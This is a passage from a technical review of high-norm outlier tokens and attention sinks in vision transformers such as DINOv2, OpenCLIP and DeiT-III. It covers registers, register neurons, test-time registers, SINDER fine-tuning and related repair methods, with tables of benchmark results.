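|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7, 84.7 | 38.9, 39.1 | 0.511, 0.512 | 11.7, 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2, 78.1 | 26.6, 26.7 | 0.702, 0.661 | 38.8, 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3, 84.8 | 46.6, 47.9 | 0.378, 0.366 | 35.3, 55.4 |

Adding registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens in all three models. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible spots and brought most of the improvement on dense tasks. ImageNet accuracy continued to improve with more registers.

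The registers took over the outliers' role. Classifying aircraft types from an outlier token in a DINOv2 model without registers gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 71.1% from the register in a model with one register. In a model with four registers, Darcet and colleagues found that all the high-norm tokens were registers.

Registers hardly changed the normal patch tokens. Position could be predicted from these tokens with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with them, and the error in reconstructing their pixels was 15.9 without and 16.0 with. Registers thus fix the small share of positions that would otherwise hold outliers, but they don't make normal patch tokens more local. The 1.3-point gain in segmentation seems about right for a fix that affects so few tokens.

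Registers can improve classification for reasons unrelated to outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the public DINOv2 models and found that the versions with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate at every size, including the small and base models, which have no distinct outliers. These two may have benefited from a better teacher, since Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller DINOv2 models from the largest one.

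### Registers in later models

Outliers reappeared when Siméoni and colleagues scaled DINOv2's method up to DINOv3's 6.7 billion parameters. After 150,000 training steps without registers, high-norm tokens appeared in sky and other image areas with little content. Adding four registers removed them. ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, but segmentation on ADE20K fell from 53.2 to 53.0 mIoU. Siméoni and colleagues write that registers gave the best performance, but this is true only for ImageNet. They tried two methods that add learned biases to attention, and both scored lower than registers on each test.

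A linear segmentation layer is therefore a poor detector of outliers, because it can mislabel a few background patches while barely changing the average score. Someone inspecting one of those patches would still get a wrong answer.

Other recent models show similarly small effects. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports outlier tokens in CLIP training on industry-scale data, where registers raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.8 on Kinetics-700, a video benchmark. Ordinary registers lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points in Wang, Ren and colleagues' *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design trained on class labels. ViT-5's rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys of patches but not those of ordinary registers. This alone makes registers match patches at some grid positions better than at others. Giving the registers their own rotary encoding fixed this and made models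 with registers slightly more accurate than models without.

Registers also don't remove a second kind of outlier, which Siméoni and colleagues found in individual feature dimensions. In DINOv3, a few dimensions have extremely large values in every patch of every image. These values grow with depth and during training. Because they affect all tokens alike, no patch stands out in a map of norms, but they can distort comparisons between tokens. Removing them after training hardly affects performance. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the model's final layer normalization, which shrinks these values, before using last-layer features. For earlier layers, that normalization can make results worse, and batch normalization or principal component analysis works better.

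### Object discovery with LOST

LOST depends directly on relations between patches, so outliers affect it much more than they affect a trained segmentation layer. It compares all the patches of an image, chooses a seed patch that probably belongs to an object, adds similar patches and draws a box around the result. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true object's box is above 0.5. An outlier in the background differs from the patches around it, much as an object does, so it can presumably cause LOST to choose the wrong seed.

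Registers raised DINOv2's score on VOC 2007 by 20.1 points to 55.4, which is still below the original DINO's 61.9. Removing outliers therefore accounts for most of the gap between DINOv2 and DINO, but the comparison is rough because the models differ in size and data.

Registers lowered OpenCLIP's score on all three datasets tested, by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge the drop in their main text, but in the caption to their results they describe all the models as significantly more usable with registers.

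The explanation seems to be the choice of vectors given to LOST. Darcet and colleagues used the attention keys for DINOv2 and the values for the other two models. In OpenCLIP without registers, outliers were visible in maps of the queries and keys but not of the values, so the vectors LOST received from that model had no visible outliers. The same token can be an outlier in one vector computed from it and look ordinary in another, so a clean feature map doesn't prove that a model has no outliers.

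### High norm without high attention

Darcet and colleagues use "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" more or less interchangeably. This causes no confusion in DINOv2's ViT-g, where the map of token norms looks almost the same as the map of [CLS] attention. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the two maps in other models and found that they can differ. In the public DINOv2 ViT-L, for example, some background patches dominate the attention map but have ordinary norms. They call these patches high-attention tokens to distinguish them from high-norm tokens.

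The distinction in that model isn't absolute. According to the paper's appendix, a very small number of high-norm tokens remain in the model's output and are enough to spoil the feature map, although the main text describes that map as much clearer than the attention map.

A large norm alone can't attract attention, because layer normalization rescales each token before the network computes its key. A token with the values $(3, 1, -4)$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, so normalization gives roughly $(1.0,\,0.3,\,-1.4)$, before the learned gain and bias. A token of $(30, 10, -40)$ has ten times the norm but normalizes to the same values, so it receives the same attention. High-norm tokens attract attention because they also point in an unusual direction, dominated by a few huge dimensions. A token with an ordinary norm can also have a key that attracts attention.

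Measuring norms can also miss tokens that are capable of becoming outliers. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied a CLIP ViT-L/14 in which two or three patch tokens per image develop very large norms and then attract much of the attention from all other tokens. When they masked the most prominent of these tokens in the middle layers, another patch token, whose norm had been ordinary, became an outlier in its place. Masking that token produced the next one, in a roughly fixed order. Masking an outlier to clean up a feature map may therefore turn a normal patch into a new outlier.

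Anyone inspecting a model should therefore check both a token's norm and the attention it receives. Registers make attention maps easier to read by removing background spots. But a map of the patches omits the attention that goes to the registers, which Lappe and Giese found to be a large share in the larger DINOv2 models.

### Smaller models and the 2% cutoff

The size threshold that Darcet and colleagues found holds only within DINOv2. They also observed outliers in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models of size B, which have fewer than 100 million parameters. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and none in DINO or the base version of DINOv2.

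DeiT-III Small, with 22 million parameters, is a borderline case. Its norms form a single group with a long tail and no gap between outliers and the rest. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe the result as visual noise rather than clear artifacts. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found high-norm tokens in this model. Adding registers only partly reduced them and improved performance modestly. If no clear boundary separates high-norm tokens from the others, registers may have no distinct group to replace.

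Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on different models, labeling the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. Each cell in the table gives the result for normal tokens, then for outliers. Values in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the models divide images into different grids.

| Model | Position, accuracy (%) | Pixel reconstruction, error | ImageNet, accuracy (%) |
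|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5, 7.6 | 337, 926 | 50.0, 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8, 8.2 | 573, 984 | 59.2, 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5, 7.1 | 801, 1,506 | 69.2, 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1, 19.2 | 383, 522 | 55.6, 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4, 13.4 | 3,945, 3,687 | 74.1, 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8, 100.0 | 3,826, 5,132 | 69.3, 63.5 |

The results for DINOv2-G, the same ViT-g, confirm the original findings, with an even larger gap in position accuracy. In OpenCLIP-B and the medium-sized DeiT-III-M, outliers hold less information about their pixels and more about the image's class. Baxevanakis and colleagues report a classification advantage of over 10 points in both models, but it is 9.8 for DeiT-III-M.

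They also conclude that position is harder to predict from outliers than from normal tokens in the smaller models, but their numbers don't really support this. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe is slightly more accurate on outliers than on normal tokens, although its average error on outliers is larger than if it had always guessed the center of the image. In DeiT-III-M, the difference in accuracy is half a point, and the average error is smaller on outliers. Even normal tokens hold little position information in these two models, so outliers could not hold much less.

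The 2% cutoff is itself a problem because it labels 2% of tokens as outliers in any model, even if their norms are only slightly above average. Baxevanakis and colleagues included DINOv2-S, which has no distinct group of outliers, for contrast. Yet its top 2% of tokens have 36% higher pixel error and are nearly nine points less accurate at predicting position, a difference in accuracy that the researchers call minor.

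These tokens also differ from real outliers in other ways. They are hardly better at classification than normal tokens, and they lie on patches that are less similar to their neighbors, whereas real outliers lie on patches that are more similar. The less similar patches probably contain more detail, which alone could make their pixels harder to reconstruct. Identifying a token as an outlier in the sense of Darcet and colleagues therefore requires a gap in the distribution of norms and a clear advantage in classification, as well as a higher pixel error.

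The same problem affects Varma and colleagues' account of what outliers encode. They took the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, copying the percentage that Darcet and colleagues measured in the largest DINOv2 model. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, on these tokens and on registers. The features of the high-norm tokens mostly represented background and texture, while those of registers represented more abstract concepts. This may be accurate for the tokens they tested, but the small model has no separate group of outliers, so it is weak evidence about high-norm tokens in larger models.

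### Swin and PVT

Outliers behave differently in hierarchical transformers, which shrink their token grid in stages. In Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, high-norm tokens appear in coherent regions of an image instead of at isolated spots. In Swin-S, patch pixels can be reconstructed slightly better from high-norm tokens than from normal ones, the opposite of the pattern in DINOv2.

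PVT uses overlapping patches and convolutions along with attention. In PVT-b2, a probe can predict the positions of the highest-norm tokens with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the convolutions, which preserve spatial relations. This may explain why PVT tokens hold position information in general, but the perfect score may have a simpler explanation. PVT's final grid has 7 by 7 tokens, so the top 2% by norm is about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same place, a probe only has to recognize it to get its position right. Consistent with this, PVT's high-norm tokens are concentrated in particular regions, and accuracy rises steadily as the cutoff gets stricter.

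Results about high-norm tokens in ordinary ViTs therefore don't carry over to these architectures, even where a map of the norms looks similar.

### The role of the objective

Darcet and colleagues saw no artifacts in a feature map from a masked autoencoder (MAE ViT-L). They suggest this is because MAE uses only a local loss on patches and never has to gather information about the whole image. Their evidence is visual inspection of the map, with no norm measurements or probe results.

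*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found massive activations in ViT-L models from CLIP and DINOv2, but none in an MAE ViT-L. In the MAE model, one feature dimension was large in all tokens, much like the outlier dimensions in DINOv3, so it didn't distinguish any patch from the others. The comparison controls for model size but not training data, since DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images as MAE.

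DINO is trained with only an image-level loss and shows no outliers, so an image-level objective isn't enough to produce them. Adding a token-level loss doesn't prevent them either, since DINOv2 does this and has outliers. DINO may lack outliers because it was too small or trained on too little data, but size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models of the same size have them.

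According to Baxevanakis and colleagues, the DeiT-III models they tested were trained on ImageNet, as DINO was, and both methods compute their loss on a summary of the image. Yet DeiT-III, unlike DINO, has high-norm tokens even in its small version. The difference could come from DeiT-III's use of class labels or from other parts of the training recipe, but not from the choice between an image-level and a token-level loss.

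Distillation makes it harder to compare model sizes within DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues trained their own ViT-L from scratch, and it had clear outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues studied the public ViT-L, which was distilled from the ViT-g, and found high attention mostly without high norms. Learning from a finished teacher may suppress high norms, which would also help explain why the small and base models have none, but neither study tested this.

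Baxevanakis and colleagues credit iBOT's masked-patch loss for the better position and pixel scores of DINOv2's normal tokens. This is plausible because the loss gives individual patches their own targets, but DINOv2 also differs from OpenCLIP and DeiT-III in data, resolution and the rest of its training.

Models trained only on masked patches can benefit from registers too. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) trains a model to predict its own latent features for hidden patches. Adding 16 registers raised segmentation on ADE20K by 3.2 points and ImageNet accuracy by 2.1, more than Darcet and colleagues gained with DINOv2. These gains suggest that a model can use tokens outside the patch grid even if its loss doesn't require a summary of the image, though they don't prove that the model had high-norm patch tokens without registers. The kind of target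 may matter more than whether the loss requires a summary, since this model predicts features that can contain information from the whole image, while MAE predicts pixels.

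## How outlier tokens form and how they can be moved or repaired

Darcet and colleagues removed outliers by training new models with registers, which doesn't help existing models trained without them. Researchers have since traced the outliers in two such models to a few dozen neurons at most. Redirecting those neurons' activations moves the outliers to any chosen patch, or to an extra token outside the image, without lowering accuracy, but switching the neurons off lowers it a lot. The network therefore needs the large activations somewhere, but not on any particular patch.

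### The neurons behind the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), traces the process in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. The important part of the network is the MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons. For the token $\mathbf{x}_p$ at position $p$, neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n(\mathbf{x}_p)$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_n$ to the output:

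$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}_p) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_n a_n(\mathbf{x}_p)\,\mathbf{d}_n$$

Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch norm after each attention step and MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumps at the layer 6 MLP, and [CLS] attention concentrates on a few patches right afterward. At the patch with the largest norm, most neurons in that MLP are close to zero, while fewer than ten are consistently very active. These few neurons activate on all the outlier patches in an image and almost nowhere else.

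Similar neurons exist in earlier layers. In layer 5, their vectors $\mathbf{d}_n$ have large entries in the same few dimensions, unlike those of randomly chosen neurons. The similar neurons therefore push a token in a shared, unusual direction, which explains why outliers have enormous values in a few dimensions and still attract attention after layer normalization.

Changing the neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changes those in layer 6, so the outlier patches are already determined before their norms jump. How this happens is still unclear. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons and note that attention layers and position encodings may also contribute.

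DINOv2's ViT-L follows the same pattern, with the jump at layer 17 of 24 and fewer than 25 highly active neurons. Its largest patch norm falls in the last layer. This may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in this model with high attention but ordinary norms, since a token can attract attention in the middle layers and still have an ordinary norm at the output.

### Finding and redirecting the neurons

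Jiang and colleagues call these units register neurons and find them with a simple search:

1. Run a set of images through the network and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For each neuron in the layers up to a chosen depth, average its activation over the marked patches of all images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (10 for OpenCLIP, 45 for DINOv2).

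The search uses only marked patches, so it could also pick up a neuron that is active everywhere. The evidence that it finds the right neurons comes from intervening on them.

To move the outliers, the researchers take each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copy it to the target position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The target then develops a high norm and attracts [CLS] attention, while the other patches stay normal. The researchers could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart this way. The same procedure had little effect with random neurons, even when they were given the register neurons' high activations. The outliers therefore depend on both the strength of the activations and the directions in which these particular neurons write.

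The target can also be an extra token initialized to zeros, which Jiang and colleagues call a test-time register. It absorbs the outliers without any training. One register is enough, and spreading the activations over five hardly changed what the other tokens received from them through attention.

They measured how these changes affect OpenCLIP's accuracy when it classifies ImageNet photographs by comparing them with text:

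| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3 |
| Register neurons redirected to an extra token | 71.3 |
| Register neurons switched off | 55.6 |
| Register neurons switched off, attention bias added | 71.3 |

Switching the neurons off lowers the model's accuracy by 15.7 points, or about a fifth. Redirecting the neurons and switching them off both remove the outliers from the image, but only redirecting keeps the activations in the network. The loss must therefore come from the missing activations, not from the change to the patches. Lu and colleagues found that another patch takes over when they mask an outlier, which also suggests that the location is flexible.

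### Effects on segmentation and object discovery

A test-time register leaves the model's weights unchanged, so comparing the model with and without it isolates the effect of the outliers better than comparing two separately trained models. In the table, attention overlap is the mIoU between an object's outline and a mask made from the last layer's [CLS] attention.

| Model | ADE20K, linear probe (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 | Attention overlap | LOST, VOC 2007 (%) |
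|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 48.2 | 0.387 | 38.3 | 32.2 |
| with trained registers | 49.1 | 0.382 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| with a test-time register | 49.1 | 0.378 | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 40.2 | 0.603 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| with a test-time register | 40.3 | 0.595 | 40.0 | 30.9 |

The 21.6-point jump in object discovery is strong evidence that outliers cause most of DINOv2's trouble with LOST. OpenCLIP gains almost nothing there, probably because its value vectors already filter out most of the outliers. Its attention maps improve by 5.3 points, but the share of correctly labeled pixels falls from 76.0% to 74.2%.

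### Vision-language models and misleading text

Outliers can also affect models that use a ViT as a component. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B answers questions about images by passing patch tokens from a CLIP ViT-L/14 to a language model. While answering, the language model attends partly to outlier tokens in the background. Jiang and colleagues redirected 100 of the image encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons to a test-time register, which they didn't pass on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the attention maps looked cleaner. They showed the cleaner maps only in example images and didn't measure whether the maps identify the patches behind an answer.

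Jiang and colleagues also used the outliers to erase part of an image. CLIP can mistake an object for something else if a misleading word is written on it. On about 1,000 such photographs, the word determined CLIP's answer 50.5% of the time. They located the text with a text detector and moved the outliers onto those patches, which reduced the figure to 7.5%. Painting over the text gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

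This is better evidence that outliers lose local content than a linear probe provides, because it shows the effect on the model's output. However, these outliers were forced onto patches with text, while natural ones lie mostly on plain background. Layer normalization may contribute to the loss. If the neurons add a vector ten times as long as the rest of the token, normalization shrinks the token's original content to about a tenth of its usual size before the next attention step.

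### Why one probe scores 84.5% and another 69.0%

Jiang and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy from a single outlier token of DINOv2's ViT-L, compared with 85.6% from [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues had reported only 69.0% from outliers in the larger ViT-g, compared with 86.0% from [CLS]. Neither paper explains why their results differ.

The larger model's outliers probably don't lack class information in general, because the two studies nearly agree on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, outliers reach 92.8% accuracy in the ViT-L and 93.7% in the ViT-g.

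Across their 14 datasets, outliers trail [CLS] by 17.0 points on ImageNet and 11.3 on Places205, which have more than a million images each, but by at most 8.2 points on the other 12. The number of classes can't be the main reason, since the gap is only 0.1 points on SUN, which has 397 classes. The probe may have been harder to fit on the largest datasets. A few huge, nearly constant dimensions can slow the training of a linear classifier, and this would affect the ViT-g more because its outliers keep their large norms to the end. Walmer and colleagues found that rescaling the features had a similarly large effect on DINO's probe scores.

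Baxevanakis and colleagues got 68.3% on the same ViT-g, so the low score isn't an accident of one experiment. But the probes could share a weakness in how they handle this model. Running one probe on normalized tokens from both models would help test this.

### SINDER's account

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, describe the outliers in terms of the network's weight matrices. In DINOv2's ViT-g, they measured an average norm of 434.0 for outliers and 57.6 for other patch tokens. The outliers point in almost the same direction, with an average angle between them of 3.1 degrees within an image and 5.5 degrees across images, compared with 72.8 degrees between all patch tokens. They conclude that outliers contain almost no information about the image, which conflicts with the probe results. But because the norms are so large, two outliers 5.5 degrees apart still differ by a vector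 of norm about 42, which could hold image-specific content.

The shared direction is reminiscent of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix. For example, if a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, five multiplications turn $(1,1)$ into $(32,1)$. The vector is now more than twenty times as long and points almost exactly along the first axis. Most other starting vectors would also end up close to that axis.

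To apply this idea to a ViT, Wang and colleagues approximate each layer by a matrix. They imagine an input with only one token, so that the softmax always gives a weight of 1, and ignore the division in layer normalization. They then fit a linear approximation to the MLP. With $\mathbf{A}_i$ and $\mathbf{C}_i$ for the resulting matrices of attention and MLP in layer $i$, and leaving out constant terms,

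$$\mathbf{E}_i = (\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{C}_i)(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{A}_i), \qquad \mathbf{G}_i = \mathbf{E}_i\mathbf{E}_{i-1}\cdots\mathbf{E}_0$$

The leading left singular vector of $\mathbf{G}_i$ is the output direction that the layers up to $i$ amplify most. After layer 20, it lies very close to the measured direction of the outliers, although calculating it requires no images. The weights therefore largely determine the outliers' direction.

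The matrices don't explain which patches become outliers, since every token passes through them and only about 2% grow so large. The ignored division also prevents a layer's additions from growing in proportion to the token, as they would in the power method. Register neurons could determine which patches become outliers by firing on only some of them. The two accounts are compatible if these neurons write in the direction that the layers amplify, but the studies examined different models and neither tested this.

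Similarly, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the largest activations in language models appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

### Repair by fine-tuning

SINDER's repair changes the weights slightly so that outliers no longer form:

1. Starting from the first layer, find tokens that align unusually well with that layer's predicted outlier direction. Skip layers with fewer than three.
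2. For each such token, compute a target from the surrounding 3 by 3 patches, giving little weight to neighbors that are outliers themselves.
3. Train the ten preceding layers to move the token toward its target. Only the singular values of the weight matrices can change, which alters how strongly a matrix stretches each direction but not the directions themselves. The query and key matrices stay fixed.

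Training took about six hours on one GPU with 30,000 unlabeled images. Restricting which parameters could change was essential. When Wang and colleagues also trained the biases and allowed changes throughout the network, nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

| DINOv2 ViT-g | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | ADE20K, linear probe (mIoU) | Depth error, linear layer | Depth error, larger decoder |
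|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 48.8 | 0.370 | 0.242 |
| Trained with registers | 87.1 | 49.0 | 0.367 | 0.234 |
| Repaired with SINDER | 86.3 | 51.1 | 0.337 | 0.249 |

SINDER improves segmentation by 2.3 points, while the model with registers is only 0.2 points better than the original model. Since both methods deal with the outliers, much of SINDER's gain probably comes from making features smoother overall. SINDER's advantage in depth estimation disappears with a larger decoder, which can combine neighboring patches itself.

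The training target is a drawback for localized inspection. The loss pulls a defective token toward its neighbors, so the token can look correct without recovering anything about its own patch. This hardly matters for a patch of plain wall, but if the patch contains a small crack, the repaired token could omit it. Wang and colleagues tested segmentation, classification and depth, none of which would reveal that omission.

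### Massive activations as attention biases

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), suggests why networks need these values. A massive activation is a single number in a token that is far larger than nearly all others. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output are massive activations, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. Setting these four to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%, while setting them to their average values had almost no effect. Massive activations occur on the first token and on punctuation, which carry little meaning, much as outliers in a ViT occur on plain background.

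Tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention and add nearly the same vector to every other token. Sun and colleagues therefore regard them as a substitute for a bias that standard attention lacks. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ in each head:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\,[\mathbf{K}^\top\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{V}\\ \mathbf{v}'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

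Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The model performed as well as an ordinary one and developed no massive activations.

Jiang and colleagues added the same kind of bias to OpenCLIP without training. They averaged the keys and values of a test-time register over 1,000 images, used the averages as $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$, and switched the register neurons off. Accuracy returned to 71.3% (last row of the accuracy table above), and no layer had high-norm tokens anymore. As with the averaged registers in DINOv2, constant values were enough for classification.

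The bias may matter because softmax weights must sum to one. Suppose [CLS] puts 60% of its attention on an outlier whose value vector is close to zero, and 40% on the rest of the image. If the outlier disappears, the other tokens share the full 100%. Their combined contribution becomes 2.5 times as large, and the later layers never encountered such inputs in training.

### Softmax or the training objective

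*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls any position that draws disproportionate attention from many queries an attention sink, whatever the cause. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model must combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. It proves that any softmax model that solves this task must have a sink, however it was trained. ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, solves the task without one.

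The theorem concerns attention rather than norms, and it applies to an artificial task. The same paper cites evidence that changes to normalization can suppress massive activations while sinks remain. Several alternatives to softmax would remove the need for a sink. One, listed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), is softmax-off-by-one, which adds 1 to the softmax's denominator so that a head can give little attention overall. This is equivalent to the attention bias above with $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ set to zero.

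A reasonable explanation for outliers in ViTs is that softmax makes an attention sink useful, and the rest of the training setup influences whether a patch token becomes one. Softmax alone can't explain the outliers, because DINO and MAE use it too and don't show them. The objective alone can't either, because register neurons work in much the same way in OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and in DINOv2, which learned by self-distillation. Testing this explanation would require training the same ViT on several objectives, with and without an attention bias.

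### Later work on added registers

Test-time registers don't always remove outlier tokens in one step. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found much more severe outliers in SigLIP 2 and had to apply the method repeatedly. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) reports that the original method reduced outliers only modestly in DINOv2's ViT-L, and that a refined choice of neurons reduced them more.

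*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers with a small amount of training. The method relies on artifacts not moving with the image content. A frozen copy of the model processes shifted and mirrored versions of an image, and the method moves the features back into place and averages them. A second copy with 16 registers learns to produce these averages from the original image alone, with most of its weights fixed. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised the average mIoU on eight text-based segmentation tests from 32.2 with MaskCLIP to 41.9.

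Chen and colleagues also found that artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP generally have lower norms than the surrounding patches, which seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues. This may be because Chen and colleagues normally use the value vectors of the last attention layer as CLIP's features, and high-norm outliers may not be visible there.

### Artifacts tied to position

Some artifacts have little to do with high norms. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) fed DINOv2 an input of zeros and still saw patterns like those in its feature maps of real photographs. In videos, the patterns stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings didn't produce them.

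*Denoising Vision Transformers* treats a feature map as the sum of a part that follows the image content, a part that depends only on grid position, and a remainder that depends on both. It separates these parts by comparing many crops of one image, because the position pattern stays fixed on the grid while the content shifts from crop to crop. A small transformer block is then trained to predict the clean features directly.

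This improved segmentation on ADE20K for all six models tested, including DINO (from 31.0 to 32.4 mIoU) and DINOv2 with registers (from 48.2 to 49.3). Neither is known for high-norm patches, so removing outliers isn't enough to clean a feature map. Models trained with labels, captions and self-distillation all improved, which suggests that this problem isn't specific to one objective.

Yang and colleagues' claim that position embeddings are the primary source of the artifacts seems too strong for models other than DINOv2. Chen and colleagues found that retraining CLIP's position embeddings helped less and less as they added registers. The denoising method lowered MaskCLIP's average segmentation score from 32.2 to 31.0.

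Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticDino*, found that artifacts in flat image regions have similar shapes across feature dimensions in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. Their network therefore corrects all dimensions together. It enlarges the feature map and, for each location, learns which nearby point to copy the features from. This sharpens object boundaries and reduces position-related artifacts, though position is still easy to read from the features. But because the vector at one location may have been copied from another, a clean map doesn't show what the original network stored at that patch.

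## Image-level meaning in ordinary patches

Registers deal with the few tokens that have extreme norms. The remaining patch tokens have ordinary norms, but they can also hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, by Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), argues that this is the underlying problem and high norms are only a symptom. Two other papers from 2026 look for the cause in softmax attention and in the weights that [CLS] shares with the patches. A fourth paper comes close to the opposite view, that most patches receive too little image-level information.

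### Lazy aggregation

A label such as "dog" applies to the whole photograph, so an image-level loss doesn't specify which patches should represent the dog. Most photographs also contain plenty of background, and attention can copy information about the dog into any background patch in a single block. Shi, Yu and Yang propose that models learn to use background patches as a shortcut, which they call lazy aggregation. The background patches come to carry the image's meaning, and [CLS] ends up resembling them more than the patches that show the dog.

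The patch score is the cosine similarity between a final patch token and the image summary $\mathbf{g}$, which is the final [CLS] token in a ViT and the average over the grid in a convolutional network. Point-in-box (PiB) is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box. The test uses ImageNet validation photographs with a single annotated object.

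| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

ResNet, a convolutional network, does much better than the ViT under all three kinds of training. High norms can't be the main cause of low PiB. Registers removed the high norms from both ViTs that had them, but PiB fell slightly, and DINO's ViT scores only 45.3 even though it has no high-norm tokens.

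The timing fits this too. While a ViT-B/16 learned to classify ImageNet, its PiB stayed between about 42 and 44 from the earliest measurements onward, whereas high-norm tokens appear in DINOv2 only after a third of training. But the DINO result shows that a low PiB isn't enough to produce high norms, so calling them a symptom can only partly explain them. Because PiB barely changes during training, lazy aggregation, as measured by PiB, doesn't explain why segmentation gets worse late in long self-supervised runs.

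### Masking, larger patches and windows

A ViT-B/16 classifier doesn't need the patches most similar to [CLS]. Shi, Yu and Yang masked up to 70% of the image by removing these patches, and accuracy sometimes rose by as much as 1.2%. Masking the 70% of patches least similar to [CLS] cut accuracy by up to 60%. These least similar patches therefore contain most of the evidence for the class, and they lie mostly on the object.

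This result shows that the pixels in high-scoring patches are dispensable, so those patches' resemblance to [CLS] must come largely from elsewhere in the image. The paper also cites it as evidence that the model relies on background patches, but the experiment removes pixels before the network runs, and the network can then store the same information in the remaining tokens. Testing whether [CLS] reads from the background tokens would require changing those tokens inside the network while leaving the image unchanged.

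Two further experiments are meant to test the proposed causes. In one, the researchers enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. PiB rose from 44 to 52, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The larger patches changed the amount of background and the resolution but not the labels, although the researchers present the experiment as a test of coarse supervision.

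The other experiment is more direct. It restricts attention in a ViT-Small to small windows, so that information can't travel far in one step.

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | PiB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Long-range attention contributes to the low scores, but it also helps classification a lot. Even with windowed attention in every layer, the best-matching patch misses the object in four out of ten images, so something else must contribute. The unmodified ViT-Small also scores several points higher than the ViT-B/16, a bigger difference than windowed attention in four layers makes.

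### A summary built from selected patches

The remedy, LaSt-ViT (short for LazyStrike ViT), changes how the network forms its summary during pretraining. For every dimension of the summary, it chooses a few patches and averages only those:

1. Treat the numbers in each patch token as a signal and smooth it with a low-pass filter, which turns the value $x_{ij}$ of patch $i$ in dimension $j$ into $\hat{x}_{ij}$.
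2. Compute a stability score, which is high when the smoothed value is large and close to the original:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{\lvert\hat{x}_{ij}-x_{ij}\rvert+\varepsilon}$$

3. In each dimension, average the original values of the $K$ patches with the highest scores.

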